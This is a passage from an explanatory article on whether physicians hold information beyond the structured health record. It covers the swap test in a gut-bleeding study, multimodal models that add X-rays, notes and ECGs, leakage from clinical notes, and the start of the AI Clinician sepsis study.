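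Her forecast still contains the sign of U, which the algorithm cannot get any other way. If an analyst subtracts the part of her forecast that depends on X and adds a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction, the error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21. A second expert who used only the sign of X would also have an error of 2.67, but her forecast would not improve the algorithm's prediction. Comparing the two experts' errors therefore cannot show which of them has information the algorithm lacks.

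### Swapping the decisions

Detecting the useful expert requires a different test, because U is not in the data. Alur and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose X is identical or nearly so, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the physicians' real decisions for these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions, then count the errors again.
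4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffled versions with fewer errors than the real decisions, with a coin toss settling each tie.

If physicians have no useful information beyond the record, which of two identical-looking patients they admitted is a matter of luck, and swapping the two decisions should lower the error count as often as it raises it. If they do have such information, swapping discards it and errors go up.

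A swap changes the number of errors only when the two patients differ in both decision and outcome, and most pairs don't. Suppose one of two women whose records look identical was admitted and needed treatment, while the other went home and was fine. Swapping their decisions creates one missed bleed and one unnecessary admission. Every swap that matters creates or removes one error of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission.

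Alur and colleagues ran the test on 100 simulated datasets from the artificial example, each with 1,000 cases. At the usual 5% significance level, it detected the expert's use of U in 94% of them. When they added U to the data, leaving the expert with no private information, the test gave a false positive in 3%.

### The bleeding study

They then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one US health system with acute gut bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the risk that such a patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die. It has nine inputs: urea and haemoglobin in the blood, systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a recent faint. Scores run from 0 to 23, and guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

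The woman with black stools gets one point each for her pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and stools, so she has at least four points before her urea is counted. Her faint adds two more if somebody asked about it. Her blood thinner adds nothing because the score doesn't include it.

Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding while in hospital, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted for bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. They treated the physician's decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, and compared it with rules for admitting everyone above a given score.

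| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Physicians sent home almost no one who later had an adverse outcome, but they also admitted about three in four of the patients who could have gone home. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have missed roughly 15 more adverse outcomes in the whole group and avoided roughly 190 unnecessary admissions. Many people would accept that trade, but a physician who has to explain a death at home might not.

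The swap test nonetheless favoured the physicians. With 100 pairs the evidence is borderline, and the p-value is easy to work out by hand. Six pairs differed in both decision and outcome. Swapping would have added errors in five of them and removed errors in one. Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results:

- The reshuffled decisions beat the real ones only if the one helpful swap happens and none of the five harmful ones do. That is 1 result.
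- They tie if no swap happens, which is 1 result, or if the helpful swap happens along with exactly one harmful swap, which is 5 results. Half of these 6 ties count, which makes 3.

The p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625. Alur and colleagues used 1,000 random reshuffles in place of the exact count and got 0.061.

The evidence was stronger with more pairs. With 250 pairs, 12 swaps would have added errors and 1 would have removed them (p = 0.003). With 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and 2 would have removed them (p < 0.001). The two patients in each of these 1,000 pairs had the same nine inputs, as the score records them. In 42 of the 44 pairs that could show a difference, the physician had admitted the patient who turned out to have the adverse outcome and sent the other one home.

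### Would a full record leave physicians the same advantage?

The result applies to any algorithm trained on those nine inputs, including ones far more complex than the score. It does not apply to an algorithm trained on the whole structured record, which would also include the patient's age, clotting tests, drug list, earlier haemoglobin results and past admissions. A physician who saw in the record that today's haemoglobin was much lower than last month's would pass the swap test without learning anything at the bedside.

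Other studies confirm that the score leaves useful structured data unused. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model with 16 clinical and laboratory variables, developed on 5,453 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. When the researchers tested it on 7,166 patients from another health system, it predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.882, against 0.768 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the score was also designed to predict transfusions and procedures. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, Shung, Chan and colleagues compared a model that uses symptoms, laboratory results and medical history with the scores in current use. The model performed better, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale New Haven Health creates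 Epic application*.

As a partial check, Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values of urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse, which the score groups into bands. Physicians still did well, with a split of 36 to 6 over 1,000 pairs. They were therefore not just reading those four numbers more finely than the score does, but the check added no new variables.

Running the swap test on a full record would be difficult because it needs nearly identical patients, and few patients match closely on a long list of inputs. Poor matches also bias the test towards finding expertise. If one patient in a pair is slightly sicker on paper, the physician is more likely to have admitted her and she is more likely to have done badly. Swapping the physician's decisions for the pair therefore tends to raise the error count, even if the physician used only the record. Alur and colleagues simulated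 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who had no other information. When they used all 250 possible pairs, the test wrongly found expertise every time.

They also showed that if the fair chance of a swap in the worst-matched pair differs from one half by e, the false positive rate over L pairs can exceed its intended level by at most 1 − (1 − e)^L. With an e of 0.01 and 100 pairs, that limit is 0.63, so the test could no longer guarantee a low false positive rate. The 1,000 exactly matched pairs in the bleeding study have an e of zero, so this problem does not affect them.

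A small study can also miss real expertise. In simulations where the data alone could not predict the outcome, 1,200 cases were enough to detect an expert who judged about 60% of pairs correctly. With 200 cases, the expert had to judge about 75% correctly to be detected. Finding no sign of private information in a few hundred patients therefore does not show that physicians lack it.

Physicians' orders carry some of their private information into the record. A swap test using the record as it stood at the end of the visit might therefore suggest that physicians add little, when the model is relying on what they noticed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating models on predictions made before the first sign of clinical suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis, and repeating the analysis with other plausible signs,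 such as a written concern. Researchers could likewise run the swap test twice, once on the record before the first order and once on the record after it. The difference between the two results would give a rough idea of how much of the physicians' knowledge had passed into the data.

### Does admission change the outcome?

The method assumes that the physician's decision doesn't affect the patient's outcome, and Alur and colleagues list this as an important limitation. The assumption is doubtful in the bleeding study because an urgent procedure in hospital counts as an adverse outcome, and only an admitted patient can have one. A patient who goes home with the same bleed is counted as having an adverse outcome only if she dies or returns.

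Suppose physicians tossed a coin to decide which of two identical-looking patients to admit. Specialists then treat 30% of the admitted patients for bleeding. Most bleeds among the patients sent home stop without treatment, so only 5% of those patients die or come back. The admitted patient would be the only one with an adverse outcome in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of pairs, and the patient sent home would be the only one in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The ratio would be about eight to one in the physicians' favour, even though they chose at random.

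The ratio in the real data was 21 to one (42 to 2), and two features of the study reduce the bias. At these hospitals an emergency physician decides on admission, but a gut specialist usually decides whether to treat the bleeding, so the person making the prediction was usually not the one who could fulfill it. The researchers could also see readmissions, although only within the same health system. I don't think this removes the bias, because the specialist still treats only patients whom the emergency physician admitted, and nobody examines the stomachs of the others that night. Some of the split probably reflects private information, but we can't tell from the study how much.

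Differences between hospitals could also matter. If one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more readily, admission would be associated with worse outcomes even among patients with the same nine inputs, without physicians having noticed anything extra at the bedside.

### Patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart

Physicians add something on average, but a hospital also needs to know which patients need a physician's judgement. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied this question in the same bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used 2,893 of them to develop the method and kept 724 for testing.

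The researchers first grouped patients with identical inputs. Even with only nine inputs, there were 669 groups, most of them too small to judge how well physicians did. Grouping patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford score gave larger groups, and physicians' decisions predicted outcomes within most of them. But a better algorithm might distinguish between patients with the same score.

Their solution lies between the two. The researchers choose a class of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use, here all decision trees that ask up to three questions about a patient's nine inputs and score. They then divide the patients into subsets within which none of these trees is much use. Formally, a subset S is "indistinguishable" if, for every algorithm f in the class,

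|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within a subset, a covariance near zero means that the patients an algorithm rates as riskier don't do worse than the others. To find the subsets, software predicts each patient's risk and groups patients into bands of similar risk. It then revises the predictions within each band until no tree can improve them. This produced seven subsets.

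Within a subset, the algorithms cannot improve the predictions any further, so any correlation between the physicians' decisions and the outcomes can be used to make them more accurate. Alur and colleagues proved that using those decisions lowers the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α compared with any algorithm in the class.

In a hypothetical subset of 100 patients, 20 have an adverse outcome, and physicians admit 60 patients, including 18 of those 20. The covariance is the share of patients who were both admitted and did badly, minus the share expected by chance, which is 0.18 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.06. The guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.06², or 0.0144. Predicting a 20% risk for everyone has an error of 0.160. Predicting 30% for the admitted patients (18 of 60) and 5% for the others (2 of 40) has an error of 0.145. The true gain is therefore 0.015, which is slightly larger than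 the guarantee but still modest, even though the physicians admitted 90% of the patients who did badly.

Physicians' decisions remained informative within the subsets, but adding them lowered the squared error across the 724 test patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362. The margins of error on the two figures overlap widely, so the improvement could be due to chance.

For each of the seven subsets, a hospital can also admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy admitted everyone in the highest-risk subset, 7.6% of patients, and left all other decisions to physicians. It performed exactly as the physicians did, because they had admitted all of those patients too. Another left a single subset to physicians and automated the other 86% of decisions. It lowered the admission rate among patients who didn't need admission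 from 77.0% to 53.6%, but also lowered sensitivity from 99.7% to 97.4%.

If adverse outcomes were as common in the test group as in the whole study, this second policy would have missed about eight patients where physicians missed one, and avoided nearly 100 unnecessary admissions. Alur and colleagues caution that it may be unsuitable for practice because, under guidelines, such rules should have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

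The policy is also weaker evidence in physicians' favor than it first appears. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, with no physician involved in the decision, did nearly as well. In the full study, this rule had a sensitivity of 97% and unnecessarily admitted 57% of those who could have gone home. The comparison also favored the mixed policy, because the researchers chose it from the 2,187 by looking at results on the test patients.

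### Private information or better use of the same data

Physicians can beat a class of algorithms without knowing anything extra, if they use the shared data in a way that no algorithm in the class does. Better algorithms will erode that advantage, but an advantage that comes from information only physicians have will last until somebody records it.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. All eight algorithms predicted atelectasis on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). In this group, the radiologists correctly ruled it out in 19% to 48% of the patients who did not have it, but missed it in 7% to 27% of those who did.

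The radiologists saw only the image, as the algorithms did, so their advantage on these patients did not come from extra information. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habit that radiologists share counted in their favour. The algorithms also gave only yes-or-no answers, and a stricter threshold would probably have let some of them rule out patients too.

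### How much is the extra information worth?

Additional information about a patient may not change their care. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the standard method, dating from the 1980s, for valuing an additional fact about a patient. The value is the expected benefit when the clinician chooses the best action knowing the fact, minus the expected benefit of the best action without it.

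Suppose a group of patients with identical records has a 10% risk of serious bleeding, and sending home a patient who then bleeds is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. If an unnecessary admission counts as 1 unit of harm, admitting everyone causes an average of 0.90 units per patient, and sending everyone home causes 2.00. Without further information, the physician should admit them all.

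A quarter of the patients take a blood thinner that the record omits. If their risk of bleeding is 28% and the others' is 4%, a physician who asks about blood thinners should admit the patients who take one, for an expected loss of 0.72 each, and send the rest home, for 0.80 each. This lowers the average loss from 0.90, when everyone is admitted, to 0.78. If the risks are instead 22% and 6%, the patients who don't take a blood thinner have an expected loss of 1.20 each if sent home and 0.94 if admitted. The physician should then admit everyone, so asking does not reduce the loss. The blood thinner predicts bleeding in both cases, and with enough patients the swap test could detect a physician who acted on it in either.

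For the admission decision, the woman with black stools is in the second position. Her score is already at least four, so the guidelines advise against sending her home whatever the physician learns. The blood thinner matters for later decisions, such as whether to reverse its effect before the camera examination, but the bleeding study did not measure those decisions.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to people and AI together in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They measure how much a new source of information could add to a person's decisions by taking the best result achievable with both and subtracting the best result achievable with the decisions alone. The same method can measure what a person adds to an AI.

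One study compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. It used two blood tests for heart damage and strain as the outcome, which avoids the circularity of grading radiologists against other radiologists. The reports contained information about the outcome that every model missed, and each model also added information beyond the reports.

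These values are upper limits because they assume someone combines the two sources perfectly. They also don't isolate what radiologists see in an image. A radiologist in routine practice usually knows why the physician ordered the scan, so some of the information in a report may have come from the physician who examined the patient.

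## Do notes, images and heart tracings close the gap?

Giving a model more of the record sometimes improves its predictions, but less reliably than advocates of fuller data assume. Chest X-rays improved forecasts of which intensive care patients would need a ventilator. Early radiology reports and ECG measurements did not measurably improve forecasts of death by a model that already had 1,587 structured inputs. Notes can help a good deal, but part of their apparent value often exists because a physician has already written the answer in them.

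### How a model combines different data

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as laboratory values and chest X-rays. A blood pressure is a single number and an X-ray is a grid of pixels, so developers must decide how to combine them. *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology* (Tariq, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard options. In late fusion, one model produces a probability from the structured record, another produces one from the image, and a final step combines the two. This is easy to build, but the system cannot learn that a hazy patch on an X-ray means something different in a patient with a fever. In early fusion, developers turn each input into a list of numbers and train one model on all the lists together. Joint fusion does the same but also adjusts the network that turns the image into numbers during training.

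Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*. They wrote the structured data as text, such as "Heart Rate: 92 bpm", added the clinical note, and trained a language model on the combined text.

Adding data sources can also make a model worse. Tariq and colleagues warn that early and joint fusion often do worse than a model with a single source, and that the large number of inputs makes these methods prone to learning chance patterns in the training data. The standard fusion methods also need every input for every patient.

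### X-rays and the need for a ventilator

The model in Lu and Nemati (2026), *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, predicts whether an intensive care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. One neural network turns the structured record into a list of numbers, h_e, and updates it every hour. Another turns the latest chest X-ray into a list of the same length, h_c. The model then calculates a gate, g, which is a number between 0 and 1, and mixes the two lists:

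h = (1 − g)h_e + g·h_c

The gate sets how much weight the X-ray gets. If an entry is 0.8 in the structured list and 0.2 in the X-ray list, a gate of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, while a gate of 0.9 gives 0.26. A final layer turns the mixed list into a probability.

The model computes the gate separately for each prediction as g = σ(W[h_e; h_c] + b), where [h_e; h_c] is the two lists joined end to end, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A model could learn to ignore the X-ray of a stable patient and rely on it when the lungs are changing quickly. Lu and Nemati do not report the gate's values, so readers can't tell whether their model learned this.

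The training set had 17,167 stays at the University of California San Diego's hospitals, and the test set had 4,292 others from the same years. The AUROC was 0.757 with structured data alone, 0.711 with X-rays alone and 0.833 when the gate combined the two. Another way of combining them reached 0.776, so most of the gain depended on the fusion method.

Between October 2024 and May 2025, they tested the model on new patients in two intensive care units. They compared it with physicians' predictions and with Vent.io, an established model that uses only structured data. They also tried two existing X-ray networks, REMEDIS and MedInsight, to produce h_c.

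| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | none (yes or no only) | 0.214 | 0.961 | 0.250 |
| Vent.io, structured data only | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.368 | 0.139 |
| With X-rays (REMEDIS) | 0.860 | 0.391 | 0.831 | 0.243 |
| With X-rays (MedInsight) | 0.858 | 0.304 | 0.910 | 0.318 |

The X-ray models ranked patients better than Vent.io and raised far fewer false alarms, but they missed more of the patients who later needed a ventilator. The figures are consistent with a group of 189 patients, 23 of whom needed one. In that group, Vent.io would have flagged 122 patients, including 17 of the 23. The REMEDIS version would have flagged 37, including 9 of the 23, and the MedInsight version 22, including 7.

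Part of that trade comes from the alarm thresholds. Lu and Nemati set each model's threshold on earlier patients to catch about 60% of cases, then kept it fixed. On the new patients, Vent.io caught more than planned and the X-ray models caught fewer. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the better ranking is a separate finding. A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more patients, but they do not report how many extra false alarms that would bring.

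The sample is also very small, with only 23 positive cases. Lu and Nemati give no margins of error, but by the usual formula each AUROC has a margin of about 0.1 either way, roughly the size of the gain. All the models appear to have scored the same patients, so the difference between them is somewhat more certain than those margins suggest. The gain on the 4,292 earlier stays also supports this result.

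The comparison with physicians is weaker still. Physicians made 247 predictions and correctly identified 3 of the 14 patients who later needed a ventilator, although their median confidence was 8 out of 10. With so few cases, their true sensitivity could be from about 5% to 51%, a range that includes the sensitivity of both X-ray models. The models' sensitivities of 0.739, 0.391 and 0.304 cannot have been calculated from 14 cases, because none equals a whole number divided by 14. The physicians and the models therefore seem to have been tested on different groups of patients, and Lu and Nemati do not explain the difference.

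This also affects the PPV, which rises when a condition is more common. About 6% of the physicians' group needed a ventilator, compared with 12% of the models' group. If physicians kept the same sensitivity and specificity in the models' group, about 43% of their alarms would be correct, more than for any of the models.

Physicians were also much stricter, raising an alarm for only 12 of 247 patients. They wrongly flagged 4% of the patients who did not need a ventilator, while the strictest model wrongly flagged 9%. Nobody knows how many patients that model would have caught at a 4% false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from the study who judged better. Physicians still missed most of the patients who went on to need a ventilator, even with the X-ray, the notes and the patient in front of them.

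### Early reports and heart tracings in intensive care

Ismukhamedova and colleagues answer a narrower question much more precisely. They used 65,366 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and trained five versions of one model, all with the same structured data from the first six hours. One version used only these data, one added ECG measurements, one added radiology reports, and two added both. Any difference in accuracy would therefore come from the added data or from chance.

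All five versions predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.897 on the 9,806 patients kept for testing. Most stays had no radiology report that early, so averaging over all patients could have hidden a real benefit. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison separately for patients with a report and patients with an ECG. Adding the report raised the AUROC by 0.0009 and adding the ECG lowered it by 0.0003, both well within chance.

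The model did use the ECG. Among patients who had one, the machine's printed statement "sinus rhythm" (the heartbeat starts in the normal place) ranked 13th of 1,827 inputs by influence on the predictions. Across all patients, whether a patient had an ECG influenced the predictions more than anything printed on it. The ECG most likely repeated information the model already had, since staff chart the pulse, heart rhythm and blood pressure in the same six hours.

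The researchers tested only limited data from notes and heart tracings, so their finding does not show that these sources cannot help. The ECG data were the machine's summary measurements and printed statements, not the tracing itself. The text consisted of radiology reports, cut off after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). To test fuller notes, they ran a smaller analysis of the older MIMIC-III dataset, which has nursing and physicians' notes. Only 20.8% of stays had a nursing note within six hours, and 24.5% had a physician's note. No combination of notes changed the AUROC by more than 0.0058, but the test set had only 263 deaths, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

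The model's accuracy fell much further in external validation, when it was tested on patients from hospitals outside Boston that had not supplied its training data. The structured version reached an AUROC of 0.833 at a hospital in Bern, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 across 208 other US hospitals. The researchers had no ECG measurements or notes to use from any of these databases, so the tests cannot show whether the extra data help elsewhere.

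Much of the loss came from mismatched records. The researchers could reconstruct only 18.4% of the model's inputs from the 208-hospital database. They also found that one inconsistency between training and testing in how they filled in missing values had cut the AUROC there to 0.594. Fixing it raised the AUROC by 0.133, more than adding X-rays did in San Diego.

A model with an accuracy of 0.727 is hard to use on a ward. To catch 90% of deaths, it had to flag 37 of every 100 patients in Boston and 75 of every 100 in the 208 hospitals. In those hospitals, APACHE IVa, an established severity score, reached 0.871 and the model 0.721 on the same patients, though APACHE IVa uses 24 hours of data and the model uses six.

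Staff habits probably contribute to the poor transfer. A simple model that had only the number of times staff recorded each item, and none of the results, predicted death in Boston with an AUROC of 0.790, higher than the SOFA score's 0.731. But its performance depends on how often one hospital's staff take measurements.

### Notes on the general ward

A larger study of patients outside intensive care also found little benefit from notes. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, trained models on 284,302 patients at the University of Chicago and tested them on 248,055 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. All the models used 55 structured variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' records, to predict whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

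The researchers ran the notes through software that finds medical terms, such as "headache", and replaces each with its own code. They tried five ways of feeding up to 360 of these codes into the model. The best had an AUROC of 0.870, the same as with structured data alone.

One of the other versions had a slightly higher AUPRC than the version using structured data alone (0.208 against 0.199), but a lower AUROC (0.859). The AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots PPV against sensitivity, and it is more informative when few patients have the outcome. When the models flagged the riskiest 5% of observations, about one alarm in eight was correct on average.

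Reducing a note to a list of terms discards much of its useful information. For the woman with black stools, the list might include "syncope" (fainting), but not that she fainted on Tuesday after a week of ibuprofen. The study therefore shows that medical terms add little to a good model built on structured data, but not how much the full text would add. LLMs that read a patient's whole chart and write a diagnosis can use far more of the text than these models did.

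### When extra data help

Extra data help most when they show the disease directly. *Unimodal to multimodal* (Idakwo, Strote and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 studies of models for heart valve disease. Only 16 combined different kinds of data, and 11 of those compared the combination with a simpler model on the same patients. The combination was 6.3 percentage points better on average, though the studies used different measures.

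The gains vary widely around the average. For diagnosing a leaking mitral valve, adding ECGs to ordinary clinical data brought a gain of 22 points, and adding heart sounds brought 11. A leaking valve makes a murmur and can strain the heart in ways that alter the ECG, while age and laboratory values are only weak signs of it. But for a narrowed aortic valve, adding heart sounds to the ECG brought no gain, and for predicting death after a valve replacement, adding CT scans brought a gain of 0.2 points.

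That last figure is less discouraging than it looks. In that study, clinical data alone gave an AUROC of 0.689. Adding 15 measurements that radiologists had taken from the CT scans, such as the amount of calcium in the valve, raised it to 0.723. Giving the model the scans themselves raised it to 0.725. The scans did contain useful information, but a radiologist could record nearly all of it as 15 numbers in the structured record.

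These gains are probably overestimated on average. About half of the 195 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected patients, and 64% used 1,000 patients or fewer. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a complicated model that fails to improve on a simple one.

The gain also depends on how well the structured model performs on its own. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares two systems that add chest X-rays to structured data. In the first, the X-rays raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.819. In the second, whose structured model was stronger, they raised it only from 0.825 to 0.835. X-rays alone scored about 0.62 in both.

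The second system gained more on a measure that let it withhold uncertain predictions, with its score rising from 0.807 to 0.857. X-rays may therefore be more useful for identifying patients a model should leave to a physician than for improving its average prediction.

The best evidence for notes comes from studies with fewer structured inputs. Ravichandran and colleagues predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.89 with 13 structured variables and 0.93 when they added admission notes. Ismukhamedova and colleagues started with more than a hundred times as many inputs, though many were summaries of the same measurement, so notes had less room to improve their model. They also used six hours of data, which leaves clinicians less time to write notes.

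Ravichandran and colleagues found a smaller gain for kidney transplants. Notes raised the AUROC for predicting the loss of the kidney within 360 days from 0.88 to 0.90, while the model already on trial in the clinic scored 0.89. Notes mattered most for sorting ambulance patients by urgency. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which balances PPV against sensitivity, averaged over the urgency levels. Their best model scored 0.39 with structured data, 0.51 with the crew's short notes and 0.56 with both. The crew's notes record why someone called the ambulance, and urgency depends heavily on that reason.

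The timing of a prediction matters because the physician may not have written any notes yet. The most relevant fact about the woman with black stools is that she takes a blood thinner. A model could get this from the physician's note, but the physician writes the note after asking her and so already knows it. Notes can therefore close the gap between a model and a physician without giving the physician anything new. They are more useful to a colleague who takes over the next morning or a specialist who hasn't met her.

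Extra data also have to exist for the patient. Lu and Nemati excluded patients who had no recent chest X-ray, so their result applies to people a physician had already thought worth imaging. When a patient had no new X-ray, they reused the most recent one, so the model could combine the current hour's oxygen level with an older image of the lungs.

Images and the structured record each supply information the other lacks. Tariq and colleagues describe a model at their own institution that detects bleeding in the brain on scans. Several times a day, it alerts radiologists to bleeding in patients who have just had an operation, for whom some blood is expected. The model has no information about the recent operation, which any hospital's structured record would contain.

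### Notes that contain the answer

Some of the largest reported gains from notes may be partly false, because the notes record the event the model is supposed to predict. In their 2026 viewpoint on shortcuts in clinical prediction, Yang and colleagues separate two problems. The first is leakage, where the model uses information that did not exist, or that nobody could see, at the time of the prediction. A discharge summary is the clearest example, and checking timestamps can catch this problem. The second is circularity, as in the sepsis models, which timestamp checks cannot catch because the information was available on time.

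Leakage is easy to miss because a record carries several timestamps. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 intensive care stays with a discharge summary dated within the first six hours, but in 98.6% of them, staff had filed the summary later. Mortality among these patients was 34.9%, against 12.0% overall. Using those summaries would have leaked information about many deaths into a model's input, even though the summaries' dates looked valid. The researchers therefore kept only information that staff had filed in time, which removed about 11% of bedside records and 10% of laboratory results.

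Structured data can leak in the same way. At Stanford, when the researchers gave the model each patient's total length of stay, the AUROC for death within 48 hours rose from 0.784 to 0.942. Patients who die within two days have short stays, but clinicians don't know how long a stay will be when it begins.

Discharge planning shows why removing late notes is not enough. Cho, Sutari and colleagues predicted which patients would go home the day after spine surgery in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026). A surgeon who expects a patient to leave may write "home tomorrow" on the day of the operation. Because that note was written before the cutoff, it stays in the data, and the model can predict discharge just by finding the phrase. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge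 Prediction* (2026), most earlier work relied on timestamps, dropped discharge summaries or deleted obvious discharge terms, which leaves subtler clues in place.

Before training their final models, Cho and colleagues trained a language model on the unfiltered notes and measured how strongly each word influenced its predictions. They masked the words in the most influential 1% that also appeared on a list of discharge terms, then trained the final models on the masked notes. Of the four basic models they trained on notes and structured data together, the best had an AUROC of 0.92 before this step and 0.93 after it. The two sets of results imply very different shares of patients going home the next day, about 22% and 4%, so they do not show the effect of masking.

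The study's choice of notes may also have leaked the answer. For patients who went home the day after surgery, it used only notes from the day of the operation. For patients who stayed longer, it used all notes up to two days before discharge. Someone who stayed five days could therefore have a note from the third day, which a patient who left on the first could not have. A sound test would use the same cut-off for everyone, because the hospital does not yet know who will leave.

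A clue such as "home tomorrow" that is recorded in time can still help a bed manager, but it gives no new information to the surgeon who wrote it. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives a starker example, in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The prediction will be accurate, but everyone in the room already expects the death.

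These problems make some strong results hard to interpret. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling*, Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025) added physicians' notes to structured data from MIMIC-III, using an LLM that also drew on published medical research. The AUROC for death in hospital rose from 0.866 to 0.920. They left out discharge summaries and notes written after the outcome, but this still allowed notes written hours before a death, in which the physician may have recorded that the patient was dying. Their structured inputs also included diagnoses from the same stay, a common source of leakage in MIMIC studies.

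Adding notes raised the AUROC for 30-day readmission from 0.673 to 0.845, improving the overall ranking of patients. But only about 4% of patients were readmitted, and the best model's AUPRC was 0.152 with notes and 0.165 without them, so the notes did not clearly make the alarms more reliable.

### Training on notes, predicting without them

Hospitals that cannot give a model access to notes during use may still be able to train it on old ones. Notes often contain identifying details that make them hard to share, and some clinics keep theirs in a different system. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Training to Unimodal Deployment*, tried training with notes in a study of 3,466 children, half of whom had a diagnosis of late talking.

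The researchers first trained a "teacher" model on the notes, then trained a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from only demographic details and codes for diagnoses and procedures. A probability carries more information than a yes-or-no diagnosis because it separates a clear case from a borderline one. Training also pushed the student's representation of each child's codes towards the representation of that child's note and away from those of other children's notes. After training, the student worked without notes.

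The student model reached an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.656 for a model that had never used notes. The margins of error overlap in the test of 694 children, so the gain is plausible but not certain. The teacher model reached 0.985, but its notes came from the visit at which the clinician made the diagnosis, so it was largely finding a conclusion already written in them.

The comparison put the structured data at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues had matched each late talker to a child of the same age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance, so none of those details could help tell the two groups apart. Even so, the gap between 0.705 and 0.985 reflects a limit that no training method can remove. If the only sign of late talking is a sentence in a child's note, that child's codes may be identical to those of a child who talks normally, in which case the student model must give both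 the same risk.

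## Can treatment be chosen from structured records?

Researchers can check a prediction of death against the record, which shows whether the patient died. Checking a choice of treatment is harder, because the record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received. If the woman with black stools has a blood transfusion and recovers, her file doesn't show whether she would have recovered without one. A model that chooses between treatments has to estimate the outcome of each, using records of patients whose physicians had reasons for choosing one treatment over another.

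Attempts to discover better treatments from structured records have scored well on paper, but those scores can depend on a small and unusual part of the data. Structured data have worked much better for the simpler job of adjusting a drug's dose by a rule that physicians already trusted.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Sepsis often makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Physicians respond with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but nobody has settled how much of each a given patient needs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for an answer in 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what to do in each situation from the rewards that eventually follow. They built the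 system in five steps:

1. They collected 48 variables for each patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments so far, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours.
2. A clustering program sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a "state", and the system treats all patients in one state as interchangeable.
3. They divided the dose of each treatment into five levels, starting at none, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions.
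4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action, and ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times.
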